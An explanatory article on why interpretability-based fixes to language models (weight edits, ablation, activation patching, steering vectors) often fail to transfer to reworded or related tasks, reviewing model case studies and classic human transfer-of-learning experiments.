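# Why internal fixes to an AI model often fail to carry over to related tasks

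## What an internal fix is, and what it means for one to carry over

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from examples, by adjusting billions of internal numbers called weights. When a model keeps making a particular error, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.8, its developers usually reword the instructions or train the model further. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside trained models, offers another option, which is to find and change the part of the computation that produces the error. An internal fix is a change of this kind, made to a model's weights or to the numbers it computes while producing text, and aimed at one behaviour.

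Such a fix often corrects the error that prompted it but has no effect on a question that a person would consider the same problem reworded. This is a nuisance in arithmetic, but it is more serious when developers use the same techniques to suppress a dangerous behaviour, because a suppression that works for only one phrasing of a request gives little protection.

### How a transformer arrives at an answer

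Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traces how the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, processes the question "What month is six months after August?"

The model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. ("Colosseum" takes four tokens in a larger Llama model, according to *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining these methods to non-experts.) It turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises step by step. The numbers the model computes while processing an input are its activations, and they change from one question to the next while the model's weights stay the same.

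Each layer works by addition. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer ℓ as

$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

where *h* is the running list of numbers. This running sum is the residual stream. Every component reads from it and adds its own output back, so the final list equals the starting list plus everything the components have written.

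Attn stands for attention, which consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Heads move information between tokens, so a head at the end of the question can fetch "August" from the middle of it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's list separately, through thousands of small units called neurons, and often recalls a fact or turns one quantity into another. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final token into a score for every possible next token, and "February" should get the highest score.

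Feucht and colleagues found roughly where each step happens in Llama-3.1-8B. The "six" reaches the final token around layer 15. The MLP at layer 18 combines it with August, the eighth month, to give 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. A small set of components that accounts for a behaviour in this way is called a circuit.

### Four ways to change the computation

Suppose a model answers "March" to the August question. Llama-3.1-8B makes errors of this kind. It gets 82% of month questions right when the gap is at most twelve months, and most of its failures come when the answer runs past December. A researcher could try to correct the error in four ways.

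A weight edit changes the model itself, so it applies to every later input. When it targets a stored fact, it is usually called a knowledge edit. In ROME, a well-known method, researchers locate the MLP layer that contributes most to the unwanted answer and add a small correction to its weights, calculated to make the model answer this question with "February".

Ablation switches a component off by replacing its output with zeros or with its average output. If one attention head raises the score for March, switching it off may leave February with the highest score. Researchers mostly use ablation to learn what a component contributes, but it acts as a fix while the component stays off.

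Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run. Feucht and colleagues ran the model on "6+8=", copied part of the activation at the final token, and pasted it into questions about months. When they did this at layer 18, the model answered "February" regardless of the question, about as reliably as it answers month questions without the patch. Patching is more of a diagnosis than a lasting repair, because it fixes one run at a time and needs another run that already contains the right value.

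A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's activations to push its behaviour in one direction. Researchers usually compute it by taking the average activation over examples of the wanted behaviour and subtracting the average over examples of the unwanted one. The model then continues its computation from *h* + α*v* instead of *h*, where *v* is the steering vector and α sets its strength. For the August question, a researcher might take the average over questions whose answer falls in the next calendar year, subtract the average over questions whose answer does not, and hope that adding the difference gets the model to count past December into the next year.

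A corrected answer does not show that the fix reached the cause of the error. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studies models that lose one skill when they have to combine it with another. It says of its own repairs that restoring a behaviour shows what the intervention can do, but not how the failure came about.

Feucht and colleagues examined the model's internal computation in runs where it gave the wrong month, and found that it had computed the correct sum in 63% of their interventions. For "twenty months after October", it computed 30 but failed to convert it into a month. Repairing this conversion might help with every month and still do nothing for weekdays. A steering vector that raised the score of "February" would correct the August question but make the model get most of the others wrong.

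### Variants of a task, near and far

A task variant differs from the original task in wording, items, format, language or the question asked, but can be solved with the same procedure or answered with the same fact. Its surface features are what it looks like, and its shared structure is the set of relations or steps used to solve both tasks.

The distinction comes from research on human learning. *Transfer*, a review of that research for biology teachers, describes experiments in which novices sorted physics problems by surface features and experts sorted them by the principle needed to solve them. The terms "near transfer" and "far transfer" come from the same research. In *Transfer of Learning*, Perkins and Salomon (1992) call it near transfer when a mechanic repairs a new model of car whose engine is much like the old ones, and far transfer when a chess player applies "take control of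 the center" to politics. For an internal fix, near transfer means that the fix carries over to tasks much like the repaired one, and far transfer means that it carries over to tasks that have little in common with it.

For the August question, the variants run roughly from near to far like this:

1. **The same item repeated.** "What month is six months after August?", asked again.
2. **New items.** "What month is five months after October?"
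3. **New wording.** "It is August now. Which month will it be in half a year?"
4. **New output format.** The original question, with the answer wanted as a number from 1 to 12.
5. **Another language.** "Quel mois vient six mois après août ?"
6. **A question that follows from the first.** "Does a six-month contract that starts in August end in the same calendar year?"
7. **A different task with the same steps.** "What day is three days after Friday?"

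What decides how far down this list a given fix reaches?

The order is only rough. Perkins and Salomon warn that "near" and "far" are intuitive notions with no strict measure of closeness. For example, the Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, and another puzzle is about monsters passing crystal globes to one another. The two have almost the same structure but look nothing alike, so carry-over between them could be called near or far.

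In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) distinguish nine dimensions along which two situations can differ, and argue that no single number can express how well far transfer works. The same caution may well apply to models. A fix could still work when the task is translated into French but fail when the answer has to be a digit, and the list would then be in the wrong order for that fix.

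### The same steps on paper, other steps inside

A fix may fail to reach variants that share the original task's structure, because that structure is a person's description of the task and the model may not solve the task the way the description suggests. It may calculate one answer and recall another from memory, or it may have two separate ways of producing what looks like one kind of answer.

The way Llama-3.1-8B calculates with months shows how easy it is to guess a model's mechanism wrongly. Feucht and colleagues found that the model does ordinary base-10 addition and then converts the result to a month, even though it represents the months in a circle, which suggests that it would step around the circle with a period of twelve. A set of 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP at layer 18, takes part in this addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Month and weekday questions therefore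 share a step inside the model, although they look like different tasks. Yet the same model fails at explicit modular arithmetic (finding the remainder on dividing by 7, 12 or 24), which looks like the purest form of the month problem.

Older work on simpler sequence tasks found only partial sharing. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a common number-like code in which "February", "second" and "2" overlap, and attention heads that use it to produce the next item in a series. One such head, in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023), handled numerals and number words well but did not output months at all. Given a month, it produced the next rank in the order.

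Even a careful description of a circuit can be wrong about which inputs the circuit handles. According to earlier research, GPT-2 small, an early model, completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) added a clause so that both names occurred twice. The procedure as described cannot choose between them, but the model still rated the correct name more likely about 89% of the time, and it reused every component of the original circuit.

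In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) built 32 variants of four standard tasks, keeping the relation between question and answer while changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. They looked for a circuit on each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. Of 136 pairs across three models, the circuits worked in both directions in 43, in only one direction in 86, and in neither direction in 7. Fewer than a third of the pairs therefore behaved as though both variants used the same mechanism. The failures were uneven, with none of the arithmetic pairs failing in both directions, and the study tested explanations rather than repairs.

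Tasks that look different can also share a mechanism. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the two-name task with one about the colours of objects on a table. In GPT-2 Medium, the two tasks shared about 78% of their most important attention heads. When the researchers adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit behave more like the name circuit, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

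Researchers therefore have to test carry-over on the variant itself. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four findings that researchers tend to conflate: that a component matters for a behaviour, that information about the task can be read from it, that restoring its activation repairs the damage from an ablation in the same prompt, and that its activation carries the computation into another prompt. The attention heads in that study could meet the first three conditions and still show no clean transfer to another prompt.

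### How a fix can fail

In the mildest failure, the fix has no effect on the variant. The model now answers "February" to the August question but still answers "March" when the wording is "in half a year".

A fix can also make a model worse at related tasks. Suppose the model overshoots by a month on answers that run past December, and an edit corrects this by shifting answers one month back. If the shift applies to every month question, the model will now answer "three months after August" with October, though it used to get this right. Perkins and Salomon call the human counterpart negative transfer, as when people learning a new language carry over the word order of their own. An average score can hide this harm, since an edit that corrects ten answers and breaks ten others leaves accuracy unchanged.

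The remaining failure is that the fix affects tasks outside the variants, which it should leave alone. Barez and colleagues measure this as specificity, the size of the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on the target and a chosen set of control behaviours. A value of 1 means that only the target changed. They report that early weight-editing methods, including ROME, substantially damaged models' general abilities, and that later methods have largely reduced this damage.

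Reach and spread are hard to separate because both can run through the same components. A repair to the 28 addition neurons could help with both months and weekdays, but a clumsy one could just as easily make the model answer 13 to 6+8. Whether a change on weekday questions counts as welcome carry-over or as damage depends on whether the model was getting them wrong before the fix, so any test needs the model's answers from both before and after.

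## Case studies of single errors repaired inside a model

The most direct way to test whether a fix carries over is to repair one error inside a model and then try the same repair on a variant of the task. Several research groups have done the first step in detail, but their work on the second is usually less thorough, and it takes some care to see what each group carried over.

### The decimal error

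Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied a well-known mistake in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, the model wrongly picks 9.11 if the question is in its official chat format or between the labels "Q:" and "A:". It correctly picks 9.8 if the question comes without these labels and ends in "Answer:".

Because one format gave the right answer, Sandoval could copy activations from a correct run into a failing one. Copying a layer's complete activations produced gibberish. Copying just the attention heads' output fixed the error, but only at layer 10 of 32. Copying in the other direction, from the failing format into the working one, created the error. For this one question, attention at layer 10 therefore seems to cause the difference between the formats' answers.

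Sandoval then tried the repair on five other pairs of decimals. In each pair, the number with more digits after the point is the smaller one, so the model could make the same error.

| Pair | "Answer:" format | Q&A format | Success of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | correct | wrong | 100% |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | correct | correct | nothing to fix |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | correct | correct | nothing to fix |
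| 3.4 and 3.25 | correct | correct | nothing to fix |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | unclear | wrong | 0% |

The model made the error on only two pairs, and the fix worked only on the one Sandoval had used to develop it. Yet Sandoval writes that the intervention "succeeds whenever the bug manifests (80% of tested pairs)", and counts four successes out of five in an appendix. The total is four only if it includes the three pairs that the model never got wrong. The table therefore contains no case of the fix carrying over to a new pair.

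Sandoval suspects that the fix failed on 10.9 and 10.11 because the model splits two-digit numbers into tokens differently. A simpler possibility is that there was no correct run to copy from. The fix copies activations from the format that works, and for this pair the answer in that format was "unclear".

The model got the three unaffected pairs right, including 8.7 and 8.12, so the error seems to depend on the particular numbers rather than on a general weakness at comparing decimals. Sandoval mentions earlier work by the research lab Transluce that also suggests this. It linked the error to neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses, and turning these down reduced the error rate by 21%. If "9.11" misleads the model partly because it looks like a date, the fix repairs a problem that most other decimals do not have.

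### A thousand runs at temperature zero

Sandoval reports that the fix succeeded in 1,000 of 1,000 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100%. The trials used a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero, at which the model always outputs the highest-scoring token. The same prompt therefore gives the same answer every time, apart from occasional rounding differences in the hardware, so a thousand runs of one question are close to a single observation. The confidence interval would be meaningful if the trials were independent, for example if they used a thousand different pairs of decimals.

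Some of the paper's numbers are also hard to reconcile with this set-up. Sandoval gives the error rate in the chat format as 95% in one place and 100% in another, although a single prompt at temperature zero should fail either always or never. A comparison of several models lists error rates such as 85% and 95% from ten runs each, but ten runs can only give multiples of 10%. One appendix presents the Q&A prompt as the version the model answers correctly.

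According to the paper, any eight of the sixteen even-numbered heads at layer 10 are enough for the repair, and the odd-numbered heads never help. But according to its introduction, the repair needs all 32 heads. The first claim would be strange if true, because a head's number is only a label and nothing in the transformer design treats even and odd heads differently.

Results about single heads also depend on where researchers intervene. An attention layer joins its heads' outputs and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them, so no part of the result comes from one head alone. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims* (2026) compares ablations before and after this mixing step for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The two sets of effects were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.057. Sandoval sometimes describes the repair as copying attention outputs and sometimes as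 replacing attention weights, so it is unclear what the experiments on groups of heads changed.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication. One would be feasible, since *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* reproduces a different study of attention heads and extends it to Llama 3.1 8B. A summary by Sandoval's own engineering school, NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, credits the repair with a 60% improvement in accuracy, but in the paper, 60% is the share of the attention pattern that has to be replaced before the fix works.

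### Carrying over knowledge of a circuit

Merullo and colleagues' repair of the colour task is a clearer example of useful transfer between tasks. It relied on the overlap with the name task in GPT-2 Medium, where the two share 25 of their 32 most important attention heads.

In the name task, inhibition heads pass on a signal to ignore the repeated name, and mover heads copy the other name into the answer. In the colour task, the model reads about three coloured objects and must name the colour of one. It always answered with one of the three colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The inhibition heads were active here too, but they spread their signal over all the colours, including the correct one.

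The researchers therefore tried to repair the model by forcing four heads to attend to the two wrong colours: the three inhibition heads and a fourth head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the fourth head raised it to 78.1%. The mover heads also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit.

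To make this edit to the heads, the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong, so they had to know the answer already. The edit is a good test of whether they understood the circuit, but it can't correct a model on questions whose answers are unknown. They also made it only on the colour task. They examined two further tasks, completing a range of years and naming capital cities, only to measure how many components these shared with the first two, and found an overlap of a quarter or less. The researchers' knowledge of how the circuit works carried over from names to colours, and they used it to design a new edit for the colour task.

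It is also unclear how often such knowledge would help. Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because they had noticed it called for a similar strategy. In a preliminary check of larger models, the two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, though some heads still played similar roles in both tasks.

### Components that work on only one variant

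In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) repaired an error by strengthening parts of the model that already worked. They gave seven models short lines of code that needed one, two, three or four closing parentheses. All seven managed one and two, but most did badly on three and four, and none of the GPT-2 models ever got four right.

The researchers then checked which token each component promoted on its own. In CodeLlama-7b, 27 of the 1,024 attention heads were at least 70% accurate for exactly one of the four counts. Six heads reached this level for two counts, and one did for all four. That head was right almost every time, more often than the whole model. The model made errors because the combined output of many less reliable components outweighed that head's.

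The repair ranks components by how many parenthesis counts they handle and how reliably they favour the right token, then multiplies the output of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In some models, this raised accuracy from 0% to around 100% without harming general coding ability. The ranking matters for carry-over because one of the specialised heads would have seemed just as good a target to a researcher who looked only at lines that need three parentheses. Amplifying that head could have fixed those lines without helping lines that need four.

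The same method also improved arithmetic, by up to about 20% in one model. Like the colour task, this shows that an approach can be useful for a second problem. It does not test whether multiplying the output of the parentheses heads would also improve arithmetic.

### The same circuit on reworded problems

In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested one fix on variants of a task. They worked with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems.

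Their method starts with problems that the model gets wrong. Another language model rewrites each wrong solution, changing only the faulty steps. The researchers then give every row of the model's MLP weight matrices a switch. They freeze the weights and search for a small set of rows to switch off so that the corrected solutions become more likely and the model's existing correct solutions stay likely.

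A model that writes freely may go wrong in places that these fixed solutions do not cover. In a second stage, the model therefore writes four solutions to each problem with the chosen rows off, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) adjusts the switches to favour correct answers and sound reasoning. Finally, the researchers switch rows back on wherever they can do so with little or no loss of accuracy. The rows that stay off are the error circuit, which makes up less than 1% of the MLP rows for a single type of problem. The researchers can leave these rows off or retrain only these rows on the corrected solutions.

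For each model, Liu and colleagues built five sets of 100 problems. The problems in a set require the same steps but differ in names, numbers and setting. The researchers found a circuit for each set and switched it off. They then reworded all the problems, keeping the names, numbers and steps, and switched off the same circuit again without any further adjustment. Averaged over the five sets, accuracy changed as follows:

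| Model | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.8% to 89.0% | 9.8% to 24.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.6% to 94.2% | 28.6% to 74.8% |

The unchanged fix helped with the reworded problems in all ten cases, by 15.0 percentage points on average in Qwen3-8B and 46.2 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The carry-over was partial, especially in Qwen3-8B, where the gain was about a sixth of the gain on the original wording. The figures for the original wording are somewhat inflated, because they include the problems that the researchers used to find the circuits. The reworded problems are also close to the originals, since only the wording changed.

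In one of the Qwen3-8B sets, rewording the problems without changing the model raised accuracy from 2% to 28%, so part of the apparent reasoning error was evidently caused by the phrasing. Switching off the circuit then added another 14 points.

Liu and colleagues also searched for new circuits on two sets of reworded problems per model. The new circuits repaired the errors almost completely, bringing accuracy to between 94% and 96%. The original circuits had reached only 42% and 25% on the two Qwen3-8B sets.

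### Retraining the circuit

The best-known results in *RESCUE* come from another experiment, in which Liu and colleagues looked for one circuit behind a mixed collection of failures and then retrained its rows on the corrected solutions. Qwen3-8B improved from 80% to 91% on GSM8K and from 75% to 78% on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 73% to 77% on GSM8K but fell from 48% to 47% on MATH-500.

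It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from repairing a faulty computation. The rows were trained on corrected solutions to many kinds of problem, which can make a model better at maths in general. LoRA, a common retraining method that does not involve finding a circuit, brought Qwen3-8B to 88% on GSM8K with the same data. The circuit seems to matter more for avoiding damage, since LoRA lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 73% to 50%.

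When the researchers retrained the circuit for only one type of problem, GSM8K scores changed less. The final scores were between 80% and 86% for Qwen3-8B and between 73% and 75% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This is only weak evidence against carry-over, because each type may account for few of the benchmark's errors.

Liu and colleagues repaired a set of failures from MedMCQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice medical questions. Accuracy on the repaired set rose from 3% to 78.5% in Qwen3-8B and from 0% to 81% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the whole benchmark, Qwen3-8B gained only one point and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stayed at 59%. One plausible reason is that most medical questions depend on different facts, so correcting the model's answer to one doesn't help it answer others.

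### Repairs that read the answer from the model

A fix can be designed to apply to new items by computing a separate correction for each question. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, built such a fix for a simple memory task. The model reads a list that pairs nouns with action words, then a stretch of distracting text, and must give the action word paired with one of the nouns. The pairs are new in every trial.

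The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations, to recover the right word. With eight pairs in the list, a random pick from the listed words would be right 12.5% of the time. On questions the models got wrong, the probe beat this by 19.6 percentage points on average. The models sometimes held the right answer internally but output another one.

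The repair compares the probe's reading with the model's answer. When they differ, it adds a steering vector that points from the answer towards the reading. Unlike in the colour task, nobody has to supply the correct word. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 16.8 percentage points on average, and in Pythia-1.4B it went from 32.3% to 75.2%. But when the probe misreads a pair that the model had answered correctly, the steering vector can push the model to a wrong answer. In the worst case, the model kept only 64% of its correct answers.

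When Ravulapalli and colleagues repeated the method with the intervention at a fixed place in the network, it corrected at most 18.9% of the errors in four models outside the Pythia family. Even when they supplied the right answer, it corrected only 13% to 37.8%, so a better probe would not have solved the problem in those models.

They also tried two variants of the task. In one, a later instruction replaces a pair, and in the other, a pair holds only within a certain part of the text. On these variants, the probe did little better than chance on the questions the model got wrong. A person would regard "remember the latest instruction" as a small extension of the task, but the repair steers the model towards the probe's reading, which is unreliable here.

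### Localized, distributed and entangled failures

Whether one fix can work for many questions may depend on how the failure is spread through the network. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, made harmless changes to 677 GSM8K problems, replacing the characters' names or writing "$5" as "5 dollars". Mistral-7B solved the original version but failed the changed one for 45.1% of the problems, Llama-3-8B for 33.5% and Qwen2.5-7B for 28.8%.

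For 60 of these failures per model, they copied activations from the original problem into the changed one, a layer at a time. This restored the right answer in 43 cases for Llama-3-8B, 3 for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. On this basis, they distinguish three kinds of failure:

- **Localized:** patching corrects more than half of the failures, as in Llama-3-8B.
- **Distributed:** patching corrects fewer than a tenth, and switching off attention in a layer helps more often than switching off an MLP, as in Mistral-7B.
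- **Entangled:** patching corrects fewer than a tenth, and switching off an MLP helps more often, as in Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers then tried fixes meant to correct all of a model's failures at once. The best was a steering vector computed from the average difference in activations between the original and changed problems. It corrected 12.2% of the failures in Llama-3-8B, 7.2% in Qwen2.5-7B (where retraining a few layers did equally well) and 5.2% in Mistral-7B. A ROME edit slightly worsened the results in Qwen2.5-7B.

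Han and colleagues take this order as support for their classification. The support is modest, because each category contains only one model and the models differ in many other ways. With around 200 failures in each of the two models, the gap between 12.2% and 7.2% could also be due to chance.

The drop within Llama-3-8B is larger and more relevant to carry-over. Patching corrected 72% of the failures when each problem received activations from its own original version, but using one steering vector for all problems corrected 12%. The right correction seems to differ from problem to problem, even when the failure has a clear location.

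### How often fixes carry over

The better case studies show convincingly that a fix is possible, which takes only one successful repair. They cannot show how often fixes carry over, because researchers pick cases that look promising. Sandoval chose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct because it showed the decimal error most severely, and Merullo and colleagues chose a second task that already resembled the first. Failed repairs are also less likely to be published.

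To measure how often repairs succeed, researchers must list the failures before they know which ones they can repair. Han and colleagues came close to doing this. With the best general fix for each model, they corrected 57 of 722 failures, or about 8%.

*Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) covers more failures and compares interventions with letting the model try again, which most case studies do not do. Of 1,423 failures, 43% needed only a retry, and in 20% no intervention helped. In the remaining 37%, retrying failed at least half the time, and at least one of four interventions did better by five percentage points or more. Sandoval's set-up does not allow this comparison, because a retry at temperature zero gives the same answer.

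The 37% figure counts a failure as fixable if any of the four interventions helps with that problem. The intervention that helps may differ from one problem to the next, so the figure still doesn't measure how often a fix carries over.

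## Experiments with people: when a learned solution carries over

The case studies of repaired models don't explain why a fix works on one variant of a task but not another. Psychologists have asked the same question about people for more than a century. They typically teach someone to solve one problem, then give them another that the same method would solve. Their experiments have produced three explanations. Learning may carry over because the tasks share parts, because the learner understands a principle that covers both, or because the learner notices that an old solution fits the new problem.

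### Shared parts

In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had a few people practise judging the areas of rectangles until they became much more accurate, and then had them judge larger rectangles and other shapes. The participants improved on these as well, but less. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share "identical elements". This challenged the belief of many nineteenth-century educators that subjects such as Latin and geometry strengthened the mind in general.

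They gave no way to recognise an element in advance, which made the theory hard to test. If practice on rectangles helps with triangles, one can say the two tasks share an element, and if it doesn't help, one can say they don't.

In the 1980s, Mark Singley and John Anderson made the idea more precise by treating a skill as a set of production rules. A production rule says what to do when a certain goal and certain conditions are present. One rule for a text editor might be: if the goal is to delete a word and the cursor is at the start of it, press the delete-word key. A researcher who writes out all the rules for two tasks can predict how much of the learning on the second task the first will save. In its simplest form, the prediction is

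$$\text{predicted saving} = \frac{\text{rules the new task shares with the old one}}{\text{all rules the new task needs}}$$

How much learning one task helps with another can depend on which is learned first. Suppose one text editor requires 50 rules and another requires the same 50 plus 50 more. Someone who learns the larger editor first already knows every rule the smaller one requires, but someone who starts with the smaller editor still has half of the larger one's rules to learn.

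Singley and Anderson tested such predictions on people who had never used a text editor. Some learned a line editor, in which the user types commands that refer to lines of text, and then switched to another. They had little left to learn, although many of the commands were different. Much of what they carried over was planning, such as deciding how to make the next change. People who moved from line editors to a screen editor, which shows the text and a movable cursor, saved less effort. The effort saved roughly matched the number of rules the editors shared.

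### Understanding a principle

Charles Judd proposed a different explanation in 1908, after an experiment in which boys threw darts at an underwater target. Light bends where water meets air, so the target appears to be in the wrong place. Judd taught one group about this effect, called refraction, and left the other to learn by practice alone.

The two groups did about equally well with the target twelve inches under water. Judd then moved it to four inches. The boys who knew about refraction adjusted quickly, while the others kept making the correction that had worked at twelve inches.

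Judd published few numbers. Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder repeated the study in 1941 with air guns and targets six and then two inches under water. They gave one group of boys no explanation, another an explanation of refraction, and a third the same explanation with an added remark on how depth matters. The boys with an explanation learned faster at both depths, and those with the fuller explanation learned fastest. However, the differences were modest, and unlike in Judd's study, the explanation helped even at the first depth.

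Shared movements cannot explain these results, because all the boys had practised the same throws or shots. A defender of shared elements could reply that the rule about refraction is also an element that both depths share. The dispute is then about what the learner has stored. A fixed correction works at one depth, but a learner who knows how the error depends on depth can work out a new correction at any depth.

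### The general and the tumour

Someone may know a suitable solution and still not think of using it. Gick and Holyoak (1980) studied this in *Analogical Problem Solving* with a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient will die unless a stomach tumour is destroyed, but the doctor cannot operate. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. Weaker rays would leave the tissue unharmed but have no effect on the tumour. How can the doctor destroy the tumour and spare the tissue?

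The answer is to aim several rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Each ray is too weak to harm the tissue it passes through, but together they are strong enough to destroy the tumour. People rarely think of this without help. Of the 42 people Duncker tested, only two found it, and both needed prompting.

Gick and Holyoak first gave people a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to the fortress, but all of them are mined. Small groups can pass safely, but a large force would set off the mines. The general needs his whole army to take the fortress, so he divides it into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive at the same time.

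In one experiment, 143 students worked from written booklets, and those given a story were told it might help. Of the students who had read about the attack, 76% found the converging-rays solution, compared with 8% of those who had read no story.

Another group read a version in which the general must stage a parade that the whole country can see. He again sends small units down all the roads, and the story describes his plan in almost the same words. But he has no enemy to overcome, and only 49% of this group solved the tumour problem. Even when the solutions are the same, people evidently do better if the original problem resembles the new one.

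A story could also mislead people. In a smaller experiment, ten people read that the general dug a tunnel under the mines. Eight of them suggested cutting or tunnelling through to the tumour, although the puzzle says that the doctor cannot operate, compared with 43% of people who had read a different story or none. In the booklet experiment, students who had read about the attack also proposed fewer alternatives to the converging rays (1.2 per person) than students who had read no story (2.1).

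### What a hint can show

So far, the instructions had pointed people to the story. In a further experiment, Gick and Holyoak left out this hint for some participants. They had 27 students memorise three stories, supposedly to test their recall, and then gave them the tumour problem. The second story was the one about the general, and the other two were irrelevant.

Eleven of the twelve students who were told that one of the stories might give them a hint found the solution, compared with three of the fifteen who were not told. Two of those three gave only a partial version and said they had not thought of using the stories.

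Forgetting cannot explain the gap, because both groups had recalled the story about equally well, averaging 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. People who got the hint learned only that something they had read was relevant, not which story to use or how an army is like a ray.

To solve the problem by analogy, a person has to remember the story, notice that it is relevant, match its parts to those of the problem (the army to the rays, the fortress to the tumour), and work out the corresponding solution. A hint tells them only that the story is relevant. If someone fails without it and succeeds with it, they had the solution in memory and could apply it, but did not retrieve it on their own. If they fail even with the hint, they may have forgotten the story or be unable to match it to the problem.

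People who try a problem first without a hint and then with one might improve because of the extra attempt, not the hint. To check this, Gick and Holyoak had ten people work on the problem, read an irrelevant story, and then try twice more. One found the solution before reading the story, and none of the others found it afterwards. Among 37 people who read about the general, 43% had solved the problem before the hint and 76% had solved it by the end.

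The groups in these experiments were small, but later results have shown the same pattern. Pedone et al. (2001) report that typically about 10% of people solve the problem with no story, 30% with the story, and 80% after a hint.

### What a second story adds

In 1983, the same two researchers had people read two stories with the same solution and describe what the stories had in common. In the new story, neighbours cannot put out a fire by throwing one bucket of water at a time, so the fire chief has them form a circle and throw all their buckets at once. People who had read two such stories solved the tumour problem more often than those who had read one, both before and after a hint.

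This could be because they had two examples or because they had compared them. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, separated the two possibilities in an experiment with 77 students:

| Stories | Described the similarities | Solved before the hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two relevant | yes | 47% | 68% |
| Two relevant | no | 16% | 74% |
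| One relevant, one unrelated | yes | 16% | 53% |
| One relevant, one unrelated | no | 25% | 30% |

Reading a second relevant story helped people notice the analogy only if they compared the two stories. After the hint, people who had not compared the stories did just as well as those who had. The comparison therefore seems to have helped people notice the analogy rather than use it, although each group had only 19 or 20 students.

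The usual explanation is that comparing examples leaves people with a schema, a general description of a type of problem and its solution. Here it would be something like "if one large force is impossible, use many small ones from different sides". Because this description leaves out armies and fires, people can recall it when they face a medical problem. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison during learning the best-established way to help people transfer what they know to problems with the same structure.

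This benefit did not last in Catrambone and Holyoak's next experiment. Some students filled in an unrelated questionnaire for half an hour before they saw the tumour problem, and others saw it a week later in a different room. Before the hint, only 6% to 11% of each group solved it, no better than people do without any story, and comparing the stories made no detectable difference. After the hint, the total rose to 71% among students who had compared the stories half an hour earlier and 47% among those who had compared them a week earlier, so many of them still knew the solution.

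Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got people to notice the analogy after a week's delay. They used three stories instead of two, asked detailed questions about the relevant parts, and reworded the tumour problem to emphasise a feature it shared with the stories. The rewording changes the test as well as the learning, so this success is weaker evidence of what people would do with an arbitrary new problem.

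The form of the example matters too. Pedone et al. replaced the story with diagrams of arrows pointing at a target. Before a hint, people who had seen still diagrams did no better than those who had seen nothing, although over 60% could use the diagrams after the hint. When the arrows moved towards the target, 55% solved the problem without a hint. Moving arrows that pointed outwards did not help. Adding a sentence that stated the principle also made people more likely to use the still diagrams without a hint. A principle may therefore make a solution easier to recall, in addition to letting people work out new cases as Judd proposed.

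### From algebra to physics and back

Bassok and Holyoak (1989), in *Interdomain Transfer Between Isomorphic Topics in Algebra and Physics*, found that carry-over between two tasks with the same steps can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. This suggests that carry-over doesn't depend only on what the tasks have in common.

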